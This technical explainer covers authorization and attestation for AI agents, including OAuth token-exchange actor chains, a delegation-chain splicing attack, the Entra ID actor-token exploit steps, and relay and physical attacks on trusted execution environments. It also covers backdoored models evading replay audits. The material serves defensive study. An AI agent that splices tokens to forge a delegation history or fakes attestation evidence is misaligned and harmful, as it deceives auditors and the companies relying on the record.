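  "iss":   "https://login.freight.example",
  "aud":   "https://api.supplier.example",
  "exp":   15:30,
  "scope": "invoice:pay",
  "sub":   "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent"
    }
  }
}
```

A token's fields are called claims. "iss" identifies the issuer, "aud" (audience) the service the token is meant for, and "sub" the subject. The "act" claim identifies the current actor, and each "act" nested inside it identifies an earlier one, so the earliest actor is the most deeply nested.

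If the agent leaves out the actor token, the new token names only Alice. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the supplier cannot tell the agent from Alice. Impersonation is safer than giving the agent her password, since the server can limit the token's scope and lifetime, but in both cases the log does not show whether Alice or the agent acted.

The standard lets the people who deploy it decide whether the server must authenticate whoever requests an exchange. Without that authentication, a thief with one stolen token can exchange it for others. The standard also has no field for the 120-euro limit, because a scope is only a list of words. A separate OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client describe the authority it wants in a structured form, which could include an amount.

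The standard also doesn't require a new token to be narrower than the old one. In its example of delegation, both input tokens expire at the same time, and the token that the server issues expires 59 minutes and 10 seconds after they do. An exchange creates no lasting link between the tokens, so if the company cancels Alice's original token at 14:00, tokens A and B keep working unless the server has some other way to cancel them. A company that wants the attenuation rules of the previous section has to configure its server to enforce them.

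### Why earlier actors are "informational only"

When the supplier decides whether to accept token B, the standard allows it to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The supplier may refuse the payment because Alice has no purchasing rights or because it doesn't know the sub-agent, but it may not base its decision on the agent in the middle.

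Jones and colleagues do not state a reason, but the structure of the token suggests one. The agent's entry contains only identity details. The agent has not signed it, and it does not record what authority the agent had or when that authority ended. Under the standard, an expiry time or audience has no meaning inside "act". The server may also have copied the inner entries from a token that another server issued. The supplier therefore cannot compare the sub-agent's authority with the agent's, which it could do with two signed links.

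Some companies will want to use the history anyway. A supplier might accept a sub-agent only if the freight company's approved purchasing agent launched it, and an auditor might want to know which agent passed on the payment. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for building, preserving or checking such a history across several exchanges, so implementers have to invent their own.

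### Splicing two genuine tokens

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, dated 26 February 2026, describes how a dishonest agent could get an honest server to sign a false history. This is possible because the server checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same piece of work.

Suppose that Alice's colleague Bob uses a refund agent, which has never worked for her. An intruder has taken over Alice's agent.

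1. The intruder holds token A, which names Alice as the subject and her agent as the actor.
2. The intruder obtains a token that identifies the refund agent. It might be in a shared log, or the refund agent might be under the intruder's control too, in which case it can log in normally and hand the token over.
3. The intruder asks for an exchange, with token A as the subject token and the refund agent's token as the actor token.
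4. The server finds two valid signatures and issues a new token:

```
"sub": "alice",
"act": { "sub": "refund-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "agent" } }
```

According to this token, Alice's agent delegated work to the refund agent, which is now acting for Alice. If the intruder copied the refund agent's token from a log, this is false, because the refund agent took no part. If the refund agent handed over its token, a kind of delegation took place, but neither Alice nor the company had approved it.

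An auditor would blame the refund agent for whatever the intruder does next. In the write-up's hospital example, a spliced chain makes an agent that writes radiology reports appear to be working for a cancer specialist, which gives it access to oncology records.

According to the write-up, the attack needs five conditions:

1. The system uses nested "act" claims for chains of more than one step.
2. A compromised, malicious or coerced agent takes part in more than one chain.
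3. That agent can present a subject token from one chain with an actor token from elsewhere.
4. The server does not check that the two belong together.
5. Somebody relies on the history for more than plain logging, for example in an audit or to decide how far to trust a request.

A supplier can follow the standard's rule about earlier actors and still be deceived by the spliced token. The token names the refund agent as the *current* actor, and under the standard, services should take the current actor into account. If the supplier lets only the refund agent change bank details, the intruder may now be able to change them in Alice's name. This is one answer to the objection that the fifth condition breaks the rule. The write-up offers a different one, that auditors will use any delegation history a system logs, so its accuracy matters.

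The evidence for the attack is thin. The write-up is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed. It is based on the text of the standard and describes no test against a running server. Its author used the AI models Claude and Gemini for the research and for what the document calls independent validation. The logic holds for a server that makes only the checks in the standard, but the write-up gives no figures on how many servers do so.

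### How the working group replied

The write-up's author, Chiradeep, sent it to the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth working group. Chiradeep and two other participants agreed about the gap but disagreed about how to close it (Chiradeep, 2026).

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who works on a draft for agents that act on a user's behalf, called the missing link between the two tokens "a structural blind spot". But she doubted that a server could list all permitted agents in advance. An agent often discovers which sub-agents it needs only while working, and listing every possible one could make tokens very large. Her group was considering an extra step in which the agent asks the server to approve each new sub-agent as needed.

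Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied on 12 March. He agreed that the standard's security section needed more guidance, but was not convinced that it needed more mandatory rules. He argued that whether one agent may delegate to another depends on the deployment, so each authorization server should assess the risk itself. He thought a standard for chains of actors was needed, but as a separate document. He also raised a privacy concern, because a chain discloses past interactions to everyone who receives the token.

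Chiradeep accepted that the more complex cases depend on the deployment, and narrowed the request to having a specification name the attacks so that implementers would consider them. Chiradeep knew of no mainstream authorization server that checks the integrity of delegation chains, and attributed this to nobody having told implementers to look. This is one person's impression rather than a survey result, though it may well be right.

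### The Entra ID flaw

The write-up cites CVE-2025-55241, a flaw in Entra ID, as evidence that mistakes with actor tokens can be severe. Entra ID is Microsoft's login and directory service for organisations, and each customer has a separate area in it, called a tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the discoverer's account, explains how an attacker with a test tenant could have taken control of any other tenant, except possibly those in national clouds, which the discoverer could not test.

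Microsoft's Exchange mail service used "Actor tokens" to contact other Microsoft services on a user's behalf. Entra ID signed the Actor token, and Exchange then wrapped it in a second, unsigned token that named the user. Anyone with an Actor token could therefore impersonate any user in the tenant for the 24 hours it stayed valid. An older directory interface, the Azure AD Graph API, added a second mistake by not checking that the user belonged to the tenant the Actor token came from.

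An attacker could combine the two as follows:

1. Obtain an Actor token in the attacker's own tenant.
2. Look up the victim's tenant number, which is public.
3. Find the internal number of any user in that tenant. Entra ID assigned these numbers in sequence, so guessing one would take minutes to hours.
4. Write an outer token with the victim's tenant and user, and put the Actor token inside it.
5. Use it to list the tenant's global administrators, then write another outer token that names one of them.
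6. Read or change anything in the directory as that administrator.

From there, the attacker could reach the victim's email, files and cloud servers. Neither requesting the Actor token nor reading the directory left a log entry. The victim's login policies did not apply to these tokens, which nobody could revoke. Changes to the directory usually left a record, but under the administrator's name.

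An even faster route was through guest accounts. A guest account in one tenant contains the guest's internal number from their home tenant, so an attacker could hop from each tenant to the home tenants of its guests. The discoverer estimated that someone could have collected within minutes the information needed to compromise most tenants, but tested only the individual steps, and only in their own tenants.

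The discoverer reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide on 17 July. Microsoft's internal records showed no sign of abuse. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official entry from September, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

Lombardo disputed the comparison with splicing. He attributed the flaw to the unsigned outer token and the missing tenant check, and argued that enforcing signatures alone would have prevented it. Chiradeep conceded that the connection was weaker than the write-up had suggested. Lombardo is right that nobody spliced an RFC 8693 chain here, since no server had signed the false claim. The flaw is better evidence for the broader point that a genuine actor credential is dangerous if the service does not check whom its holder may act for.

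### Checks before the server issues a token

The simplest repair uses a claim that RFC 8693 already contains. "may_act" names a party that is allowed to act for the token's subject. If Alice's token includes

```
"sub": "alice",
"may_act": { "sub": "agent" }
```

the server can refuse an exchange in which anyone else is the actor. Token A would in turn name the sub-agent, and the intruder's request with the refund agent's token would fail. But the claim is optional, and the standard does not oblige a server to enforce it. It also does nothing if the permitted agent is itself compromised, and the server has to know the sub-agent's name when it issues token A.

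Dissanayaka's group was also considering a second check, in which the audience of the subject token must match the subject of the actor token. If token A has "sub-agent" as its audience, nobody can exchange it together with the refund agent's token. Chiradeep supported the idea but listed several ways around it:

- The compromised agent can first ask the server for a version of Alice's token addressed to the refund agent. If the server agrees without checking that the agent may delegate to it, the splice has only moved one step earlier.
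- The audience claim is optional in this token format, and a token without one cannot be matched. A token with several audiences matches several actors.
- A refresh token, which a client uses to get new access tokens, can keep a delegation alive after Alice has withdrawn it, unless the server checks again at each renewal.

Chiradeep therefore recommended both checks, together with the approval step for each new sub-agent. However, each handover then needs another exchange with the server, and no agent can delegate if the server goes down. The supplier also gains no new evidence, because token B looks the same whether or not the server made these checks.

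### Receipts and signatures for each step

Other proposals put evidence about each step into the token. The following are all individual Internet-Drafts.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors in several kinds of token. The April version expires on 1 November 2026. In a companion draft, McGuinness adds signed receipts. Each one records which issuer added an actor to the chain and which key the token was bound to at that point. The receipts are linked, so a service can check earlier steps without relying only on the issuer of the latest token.

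Receipts are most useful when a request passes through several organisations. If the supplier's own authorization server replaces token B with a new token, the supplier's API could still check the company's receipts for the first two steps. If one server issues every token, the receipts come from a party that the supplier already had to trust. Receipts do not prevent splicing, because a server that accepts a mismatched pair of tokens will also sign a receipt for the result.

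Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, have the delegating agent sign as well. Their draft, dated 6 June 2026 and due to expire on 8 December, adds a list of delegation records to the token, with the latest first. For the step from Alice's agent to the sub-agent, a record could look like this:

```
{
  "delegator_id":         "spiffe://freight.example/agent",
  "delegatee_id":         "spiffe://freight.example/sub-agent",
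  "delegation_timestamp": 15:05,
  "scope":                "invoice:pay",
  "root_evidence_ref":    "alice-consent-81",
  "delegator_signature":  signature by the agent,
  "as_signature":         signature by the server
}
```

The draft requires the server's signature and recommends the agent's. With both signatures, a compromised server cannot invent a delegation by the agent, and the agent cannot later deny one it made. Without the agent's signature, the supplier has to trust the server alone. The draft also requires each step's scope to be the same as or narrower than the previous step's. A record can contain a machine-readable policy, which could hold the 120-euro limit.

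The list of signed fields is weak because it contains neither Alice's name nor a hash of the previous record. The field "root_evidence_ref", which points to Alice's original consent, can tie the record to her request, but some deployments may leave it out. Without it, a record of the same agent delegating to the same sub-agent for Bob would differ only in details such as the time, and the supplier would have to rely on the server's signature over the whole token to tell the two apart. Adding a hash of the previous record, as in the previous section, would fix this.

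Prasad and colleagues make the chain cumulative. Their draft of 15 June 2026, which expires on 17 December, gives the whole workflow a fixed identifier and offers two levels of evidence. In the "declared" profiles, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In the "verified" profiles, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running commitment that links the latest step to those before it. An earlier version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Addepalli, 2026), came out on 25 February, one day before the date on the splicing write-up. It would have replaced the nested "act" claim, which the June draft keeps and supplements with this evidence.

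In this design, an agent joins the chain only when it acts towards another party, not when it receives a token. The sub-agent would join when it requested a token to use at the supplier, and in a verified profile it would sign a proof then. An intruder who copied a token from the refund agent would also need that agent's private key to add it to Alice's chain. However, an intruder who completely controls the refund agent can produce a valid proof.

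Each level of evidence comes in three versions, which disclose the full chain, selected actors or only the current actor. This partly addresses Lombardo's privacy objection. But the supplier cannot base a decision on actors it cannot see, so a company that hides its purchasing agent cannot expect the supplier to check for that agent.

The proposals ask the supplier to trust different parties:

| Proposal | What it adds | What the supplier still has to trust |
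|---|---|---|
| "may_act" and matching audiences | A check before the server issues a token | That the server made the check and permits the right agents |
| Receipts, by McGuinness | A signature from the issuer that added each actor | Every issuer on the path, and the checks each one made |
| Delegation records, by Liu and colleagues | The server's signature and, optionally, the delegating agent's | The server, and whoever links each agent's name to its key |
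| Verified profiles, by Prasad and colleagues | A proof signed by each actor | Each actor's control of its key, and its judgement in delegating |

For the freight company, the check before issuing a token is the best place to start. Only this measure can stop a compromised agent from delegating without approval, whereas signatures mainly help to establish afterwards who made the delegation. Signed steps become more valuable once several companies' servers are involved and none of them knows the whole path.

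### Evidence of the human's approval

All these chains start with Alice, but an ordinary OAuth token contains the server's statement that she is the subject, not an approval that she signed. Two proposals focus on this first link.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with two more tokens. One identifies the agent and describes its properties. The other records the delegation and its limits, and refers to both the agent's token and the token from the user's login. The supplier could then distinguish Alice from her agent and see how they are connected. They also suggest translating a user's ordinary-language permissions into access rules that a computer can enforce and a person can audit. The translation would need checking as well as the signature, because a signature can be valid even if the rule isn't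 what Alice intended.

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP), a 2026 proposal, ties a human's approval to a session and adds a signed entry each time an agent delegates. A recipient can verify the record offline with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier, so verification doesn't depend on a server that is always available. The recipient still has to trust that the issuer recorded a real approval.

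### When the supplier has its own authorization server

So far the supplier has accepted tokens from the freight company's server, but many suppliers would rather issue their own. The IETF working-group draft *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) describes how a client can obtain such a token. The client first uses token exchange at its own company's server to get a signed grant, then presents the grant to the other organisation's server, which issues an access token.

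The identity assertion grant, another working-group draft, applies this pattern to a company's identity provider, the system where its employees log in. For Alice, it would work like this:

1. Alice logs in, and the identity provider issues an ID token that describes her login.
2. The agent's software exchanges the ID token at the provider for a grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server. The provider can refuse if company policy does not allow this agent to use the supplier.
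3. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token for the API.

The company can therefore approve or refuse each new connection between its employees' agents and outside services. The version Lombardo quoted in March 2026 also recommends that the supplier's server not issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the agent presents the grant again, and when the grant expires, the agent has to return to the identity provider for a new one.

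This limits how long an agent can keep its access after the company decides to end it. If a grant lasts five minutes and an access token lasts ten, an agent that obtained its grant just before the company cut it off could continue for at most 15 minutes. The agent's software may hold a refresh token from Alice's original login, which lets it renew access without her. The company can therefore stop the agent only if the identity provider also refuses the refresh token.

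The supplier has to trust the company's provider to identify Alice correctly, and the provider cannot control what the supplier's server puts in the final token. The delegation history can get lost between them. Liu and colleagues note that the chaining draft does not specify how one server should represent the claims it takes over from another, and they propose their own delegation records as a format.

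### Agents as workloads

Every token in this section has to identify the agent. One model for doing this, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), treats an agent like any other workload, meaning a running program that gets its identity from the platform hosting it. AIMS is described in a 2026 IETF Internet-Draft on authentication and authorization for AI agents. It combines existing workload identity standards, such as SPIFFE, with OAuth for delegated access, rather than defining a separate protocol for agents.

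Liu and colleagues similarly identify agents by SPIFFE names or references to workload identity tokens. The supplier uses these identifiers to look up the public key that verifies an agent's signature. If it cannot find a trusted key, it must treat the signature as unverifiable.

A name can still cover more than one program. A company may run fifty copies of its payment agent to handle the load. In Chiradeep's example, a token is addressed to "agent-x-service", but the program presenting its credentials is "agent-x-instance-47". A server that requires the two names to match exactly will reject a legitimate request, so it needs a reliable list of which copies belong to which service. Lombardo reported that the working group had already discussed whether a client's identifier should refer to one running copy or to the function that all the copies perform.

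If all copies share a name, the freight company cannot tell which copy delegated the 120 euros, just as with a shared key. Whichever naming scheme is used, the hosting platform decides which running program receives the name, so the supplier has to trust the platform as well as the authorization server.

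## Attesting the runtime in which the agent runs

Remote attestation provides hardware evidence of which program is running, in addition to the hosting platform's own claim. A chip signs a statement about the software loaded on the machine, and a remote verifier checks it. If the check succeeds, the supplier learns which build of the runtime holds the sub-agent's key, as well as the name the platform gave it.

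### Who produces, checks and uses the evidence

The standard vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, an informational IETF document. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define a set of roles, which apply to the 120-euro payment as follows:

- The attester is the machine that runs the sub-agent. It produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own hardware and software.
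- The endorser is usually the chip's manufacturer. It vouches that the chip measures software and signs evidence correctly.
- The reference value provider publishes the measurements to expect. This could be the freight company or the firm that wrote the runtime.
- The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party is the supplier, which applies its own policy to that result.

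One organisation can hold several roles, so the supplier could run its own verifier, but evidence varies by chip and can be complex. According to a 2026 working-group draft listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence. The draft defines a common format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, that manufacturers and software firms can use to give verifiers their endorsements and reference values.

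The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "passport" model, the sub-agent's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the supplier. In the "background-check" model, the machine sends the evidence to the supplier, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. The machine can show one passport to several suppliers, none of which has to see the raw evidence. But the supplier has to accept a verifier that the other side may have chosen, and the result may be old by the time it arrives. For a payment, a background check with a verifier of the supplier's choice is safer.

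An Entity Attestation Token, defined in IETF RFC 9711, can carry either evidence or results. It is a signed set of claims, much like an OAuth token, with standard names for claims such as the nonce, the device's identity and the measurements.

### One exchange, from nonce to payment

Two kinds of hardware commonly produce the evidence. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that keeps keys and a record of what the machine has loaded. It does not inspect anything itself. As Birkholz and colleagues note, another component has to feed it the measurements, which are hashes of code or configuration. The TPM stores them in registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

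```
new value = H(old value + measurement)
```

Here *H* is a hash function. The final value depends on every item the machine loaded and on their order, so malicious software that starts late cannot erase the record of its own loading.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the rest of the machine from reading or changing its contents. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. This isolation is meant to prevent even the cloud provider's administrators from reading the sub-agent's private key.

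Suppose that the sub-agent runs in such a virtual machine and that the supplier uses the background-check model:

1. The supplier sends a nonce *N*.
2. Software inside the virtual machine has already generated the key pair PK_sub and SK_sub. It now hashes *N* together with PK_sub and passes the hash to the chip.
3. The chip puts that hash in a report, together with the measurement it took when the virtual machine started, and signs the report:

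```
report = {
  measurement: H(virtual machine image),
  firmware:    version of the chip's security firmware,
  data:        H(N + PK_sub)
}                                  signed with SK_chip
```

4. The sub-agent sends the supplier the report, PK_sub and the certificates that lead from the manufacturer's root key to the chip's key. The supplier forwards all of it, with *N*, to the verifier.
5. The verifier follows the certificates from the manufacturer's root key, which it already holds, and checks the chip's signature.
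6. It recomputes H(*N* + PK_sub) and compares the answer with the report.
7. It looks up the measurement among the reference values and rejects firmware versions with known flaws.
8. It returns a result such as "PK_sub belongs to payment runtime 4.2, on current firmware".
9. The supplier decides whether that is good enough for a payment of 120 euros. If it is, the sub-agent signs the payment request with SK_sub.

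The chip signed a report that contains a hash of PK_sub, but it does not receive the payment. Because of that report, and because the measured software keeps SK_sub private, the supplier can treat a later signature made with SK_sub as coming from that software. PK_sub is also the key in the agent's credential for the sub-agent, which links the delegation chain to the evidence about the runtime.

This inheritance depends on how the software handles the key. AMD's chip copies the data field into the report without interpreting it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in their September draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, that valid evidence therefore does not show how the software generated the key or whether anyone else has a copy. The verifier can infer this only from the measured program, and only if somebody has checked that the program generates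 its key inside the environment and never exports it. Even then, the key may be weak. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success.

### What a measurement can cover

The chip usually measures only the first piece of software. That software measures the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the application. Birkholz and colleagues call this layered attestation. In their example, read-only startup code measures a bootloader, which measures an operating system kernel. An agent adds more layers because its runtime can hash its tool list and prompt before accepting any work.

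| Part of the agent | Can evidence cover it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Yes | Plug-ins loaded later need measurements of their own |
| Tool list | Yes | A tool on another server can change while its description stays the same |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Yes, if the text is fixed | A prompt assembled for each task has no reference value |
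| Model weights (the numbers that training produced) | Yes, if they run on attested hardware | The graphics processors need attestation too |
| Conversation | Usually not | It changes with every message |
| Retrieved text, such as an invoice | Usually not | Nobody can list the good invoices in advance |
| A model reached through another company's API | No | The evidence covers only the software that calls the API |

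Hashing the conversation and the invoices takes microseconds, but a verifier has no approved values to compare the hashes with because the content is new. A log of the hashes can still help an investigator establish later which invoice the model read.

The restriction in the last row of the table is serious because many agents are small programs that send their text to a large model elsewhere. Even if the sub-agent's runtime is exactly what the company approved, the evidence would not show which model produced the decision to pay. The model's provider could attest its own machines, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the hardware for this is unavailable in most current deployments of this kind.

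### Binding an agent's identity to its tools

Zhou's preprint is mainly about the tool list. Agents now pick up new tools while they work, often through MCP, a protocol that connects models to outside tools. An agent that the company certified to read invoices could later acquire a web browser, and its certificate would remain valid. Measuring the program does not necessarily reveal the change. Zhou's example is BAID, a system that proves cryptographically which program an agent ran. The program file stays the same when the agent discovers a new tool, so the proof still succeeds.

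Zhou's remedy is a "capability-bound certificate", an X.509 certificate with a hash of the tool list:

```
H_cert = SHA-256(for each tool: name, version, code hash, permissions)
```

Before each access, the verifier hashes the agent's current tools and refuses access if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. A person or organisation then has to approve the new list of tools and issue a new certificate. For a closed-source tool, the code hash covers only the public description, so the provider can change the code without changing the hash. A separate field in the certificate gives the model's provider, name and version, but no hash of its weights. The certificate has no field for the system prompt, and it excludes the conversation and the agent's memory by design because they change all the time.

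Frequent updates could make this tedious. Zhou estimates about 520 certificate operations a year for an agent with ten tools and weekly updates, and suggests approving whole ranges of versions to reduce the work. But a certificate that accepts any 2.x version of a tool would also accept a malicious version 2.7.

In the prototype, written in Rust and Python, the checks and logging together added about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call, which typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. On an Apple M2 computer, checking a chain of two certificates took 66 microseconds, checking a chain of five took 164, and hashing a list of 100 tools took 52. A version that hides most of the certificate from the verifier needed 13.8 milliseconds per verification. Zhou also ran a research assistant made up of five agents with real calls to Anthropic's Claude models. A run took about 60 seconds, including 10 milliseconds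 for the checks and logging. The checks raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls.

In the same pipeline, the prototype detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, a replaced tool and a swapped model. OAuth alone would have detected none, according to Zhou's comparison. However, Zhou designed the attacks, and each one breaks a rule that the prototype checks. The result shows that the checks work as intended, but it is weak evidence that they would detect an attacker who knows them and adapts. Two further attacks in the paper rely on text planted in a tool's output, and the log only helps to trace their damage afterwards.

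Zhou proposes replay for models that nobody can attest in hardware. An auditor runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the two outputs character by character. This works only if the model gives roughly the same answer twice. Across nine models from seven providers, with randomness set to zero, the average match between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Outputs from different providers' models matched at 0.114 on average. The best threshold for telling models apart was 0.146, so an honest replay of Kimi K2.5 would often fail. The paper reports 5,400 calls, but the nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions it describes would make 9,000.

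If *n* replays on random prompts all pass, Zhou can bound the share of prompts on which a substituted model would fail the comparison. At a confidence of 1 − α:

```
share ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)
```

With 200 prompts and 99% confidence, the bound is 2.3% of prompts. A backdoor that acts only on invoices with a certain reference number would easily stay below that. However, when Zhou trained backdoors into three small open models, their ordinary outputs changed too, and replay detected at least 90% of the substitutions in every configuration. Zhou acknowledges that stealthier methods of planting a backdoor remain untested.

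Zhou leaves integration with TPMs and TEEs to future work, which is the most important gap for the supplier. A compromised runtime could report the approved tool list while using a different one. A gateway would detect calls to unlisted tools, but only if the calls pass through it. Hardware attestation could help expose this. If the measured runtime hashes its own tool list and puts the result in the chip's report next to PK_sub, the supplier can compare that hash with the one in the company's certificate. The supplier would then rely on the hardware to verify the program that reports the list and on the company to vouch for the list itself.

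### Fresh signatures on old measurements

An intruder who has recorded the sub-agent's evidence could send it again tomorrow, after the company has withdrawn that version of the runtime. The nonce prevents this because the old report contains yesterday's value. The supplier needs to check the nonce every time because an attacker can replay stale evidence within one connection as well as across several, according to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026).

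The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed measurement may be hours old. Suppose the virtual machine starts at 9:00 and an intruder uses a bug to break into the running agent at 11:00. At 15:10 the chip signs a report containing the supplier's fresh nonce and the measurement from 9:00. Every check succeeds because the intruder changed the program's memory, not the image the chip measured at startup.

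The company can narrow this gap by starting a new virtual machine for each task. If it starts one for the sub-agent at 15:05 and the credential expires at 15:30, the measurement is never more than 25 minutes old, and an intruder has no long-running program to attack. Repeating the attestation during a long connection also helps, but it detects only changes that the runtime measures. Sardar and colleagues consider continuous attestation necessary in most uses.

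### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Attestation evidence can be fresh and correct but describe a different computer from the one being checked. Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack. A user sends a computer a challenge to check whether it is free of malware. Malware on the computer forwards the challenge to the attacker's own machine, which has a genuine TPM and runs exactly the approved software. The malware then returns that machine's valid response to the user, who cannot tell which TPM produced it.

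Putting PK_sub in the report defeats the simplest form of this attack on the supplier, because the intruder can obtain a report from a genuine runtime but cannot sign the payment with that runtime's key. The defence fails if the key leaks, and recent research has concentrated on that case.

Most of that research concerns attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In these designs the server usually attests itself to the client. In the example, the freight company is the client when it connects to the cloud machine to hand over Alice's invoices, and it wants to be sure that they reach its own runtime.

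*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal to the IETF. Both send the evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker on the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. If the attacker has broken the protection of just one such machine, the attacker can read the invoices. The freight company can prevent this by also demanding a certificate that names its own server.

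A second group of attacks works even when the diversion problem has been solved. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked at protocols that deliver the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which both sides agree on their encryption keys. They wanted to know whether the evidence belongs to the same connection on both sides. Stated formally, for any evidence *ev* and any keys *x* and *y*:

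```
client accepts ev with key x  and  server issues ev with key y   ⇒   x = y
```

They used ProVerif, which searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of binding the evidence. None tied the evidence to the key that encrypts the actual data. If the evidence contains only the client's nonce, an attacker in the middle can pass the nonce to a genuine agent and return that agent's evidence to the client. If it contains the server's temporary public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, but can then set up their own connection with the client and present the genuine agent's evidence.

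The underlying reason is that the two sides have not finished authenticating each other during the handshake, so the final encryption key does not exist when the server has to produce its evidence. Sardar and colleagues therefore recommend attesting after the handshake and including in the evidence a value derived from the finished connection. This applies the channel binding described earlier to attestation.

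The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, published on 26 March 2026, describes the flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. It affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware, and no patch was available at the time. According to the entry, an attacker first needs the temporary private key, which might leak through physical access to the server, a flaw in the processor or a side channel (information that escapes through timing or similar effects).

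Cocos AI's developers later changed the design. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic report that they now bind the evidence to the handshake's encryption key and regard the flaw as formally mitigated. This is insufficient by the standard of Sardar and colleagues, because that key protects only the last handshake message and a different key protects the data. In September, another firm, Privasys, moved attestation from during the handshake to after it.

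Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the error lay in how the protocols connected the hardware's signatures to a network session. The signatures themselves were sound, so the findings don't show a failure of TEEs in general. Van Lare is a vice-president at Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the distinction is correct and the database entry supports it. The freight company can therefore fix the relay problem by changing the protocol, without new hardware. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents one such change, which ties the attestation to the current connection, checks the server's identity separately and leaves existing applications as they are. The paper describes an implementation tested on a server with Hygon's TEE technology.

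### When someone has physical access to the server

All of this assumes that the chip's signing key stays secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine this assumption when the attacker has physical access to the server. Each uses a device attached to the server's memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About 50 dollars | Data protected by Intel SGX; AMD SEV-SNP's attestation |
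| WireTap | DDR4 | Under 1,000 dollars | The key with which Intel SGX signs evidence |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under 1,000 dollars | Keys protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys |

TEE.fail matters most for new systems because it works on current servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers obtained attestation keys from what they called "fully updated machines in trusted status". They also used the keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, so that an attacker could run AI workloads unprotected while customers received valid evidence. The news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* attributes all three attacks to the chips' deterministic memory encryption. The same data encrypted with the same key always gives the same result, so an observer can learn from the repetition.

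The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, a notice dated 28 October 2025, rules out mitigations because SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent physical attacks. SC Media reported that Intel does not intend to issue mitigations either.

That position is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger, who would have to break into a guarded data centre. It is much less reasonable for the supplier, which wants evidence about a machine that somebody else controls. If the freight company runs the agent on its own server, a dishonest employee there has all the access the attack needs. With an extracted attestation key, the employee could sign a report that identifies any program as payment runtime 4.2. The supplier would see a genuine manufacturer's certificate and an approved measurement. A stolen attestation key also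 makes the diversion attack practical, because the attacker needs to compromise only one machine.

One response is to check who owns the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own servers, so that a verifier accepts evidence only from machines in places where physical attacks are infeasible. This would also counter relays, at least where the evidence is bound to the server's certificate and the key could leak only through a physical attack. Birkholz and colleagues had already suggested that owners might run their own endorser for the same reason. The drawback is that the supplier must trust the cloud provider's guards and technicians as well as the chip's manufacturer, and TEEs were supposed to make trust in the provider's staff unnecessary. This is still better than trusting the freight company's server room, because a large cloud provider has little to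 gain from a 120-euro payment.

### Approved software can still be unsafe

If none of these attacks took place, the evidence is fresh, comes from the right machine and carries the signature of an intact chip. The supplier then knows that a particular build of the runtime started on that machine and controls PK_sub, but not whether the build is any good.

A measurement is a hash, and a reference value is a hash that somebody put on a list. If payment runtime 4.2 has a bug that pays each invoice twice, every machine that runs it will produce the same measurement, and that measurement will match the list because the chip correctly reports which software is running. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this when they write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". Whoever approved the build decided what counts as good, so the supplier depends on the quality of that person's review.

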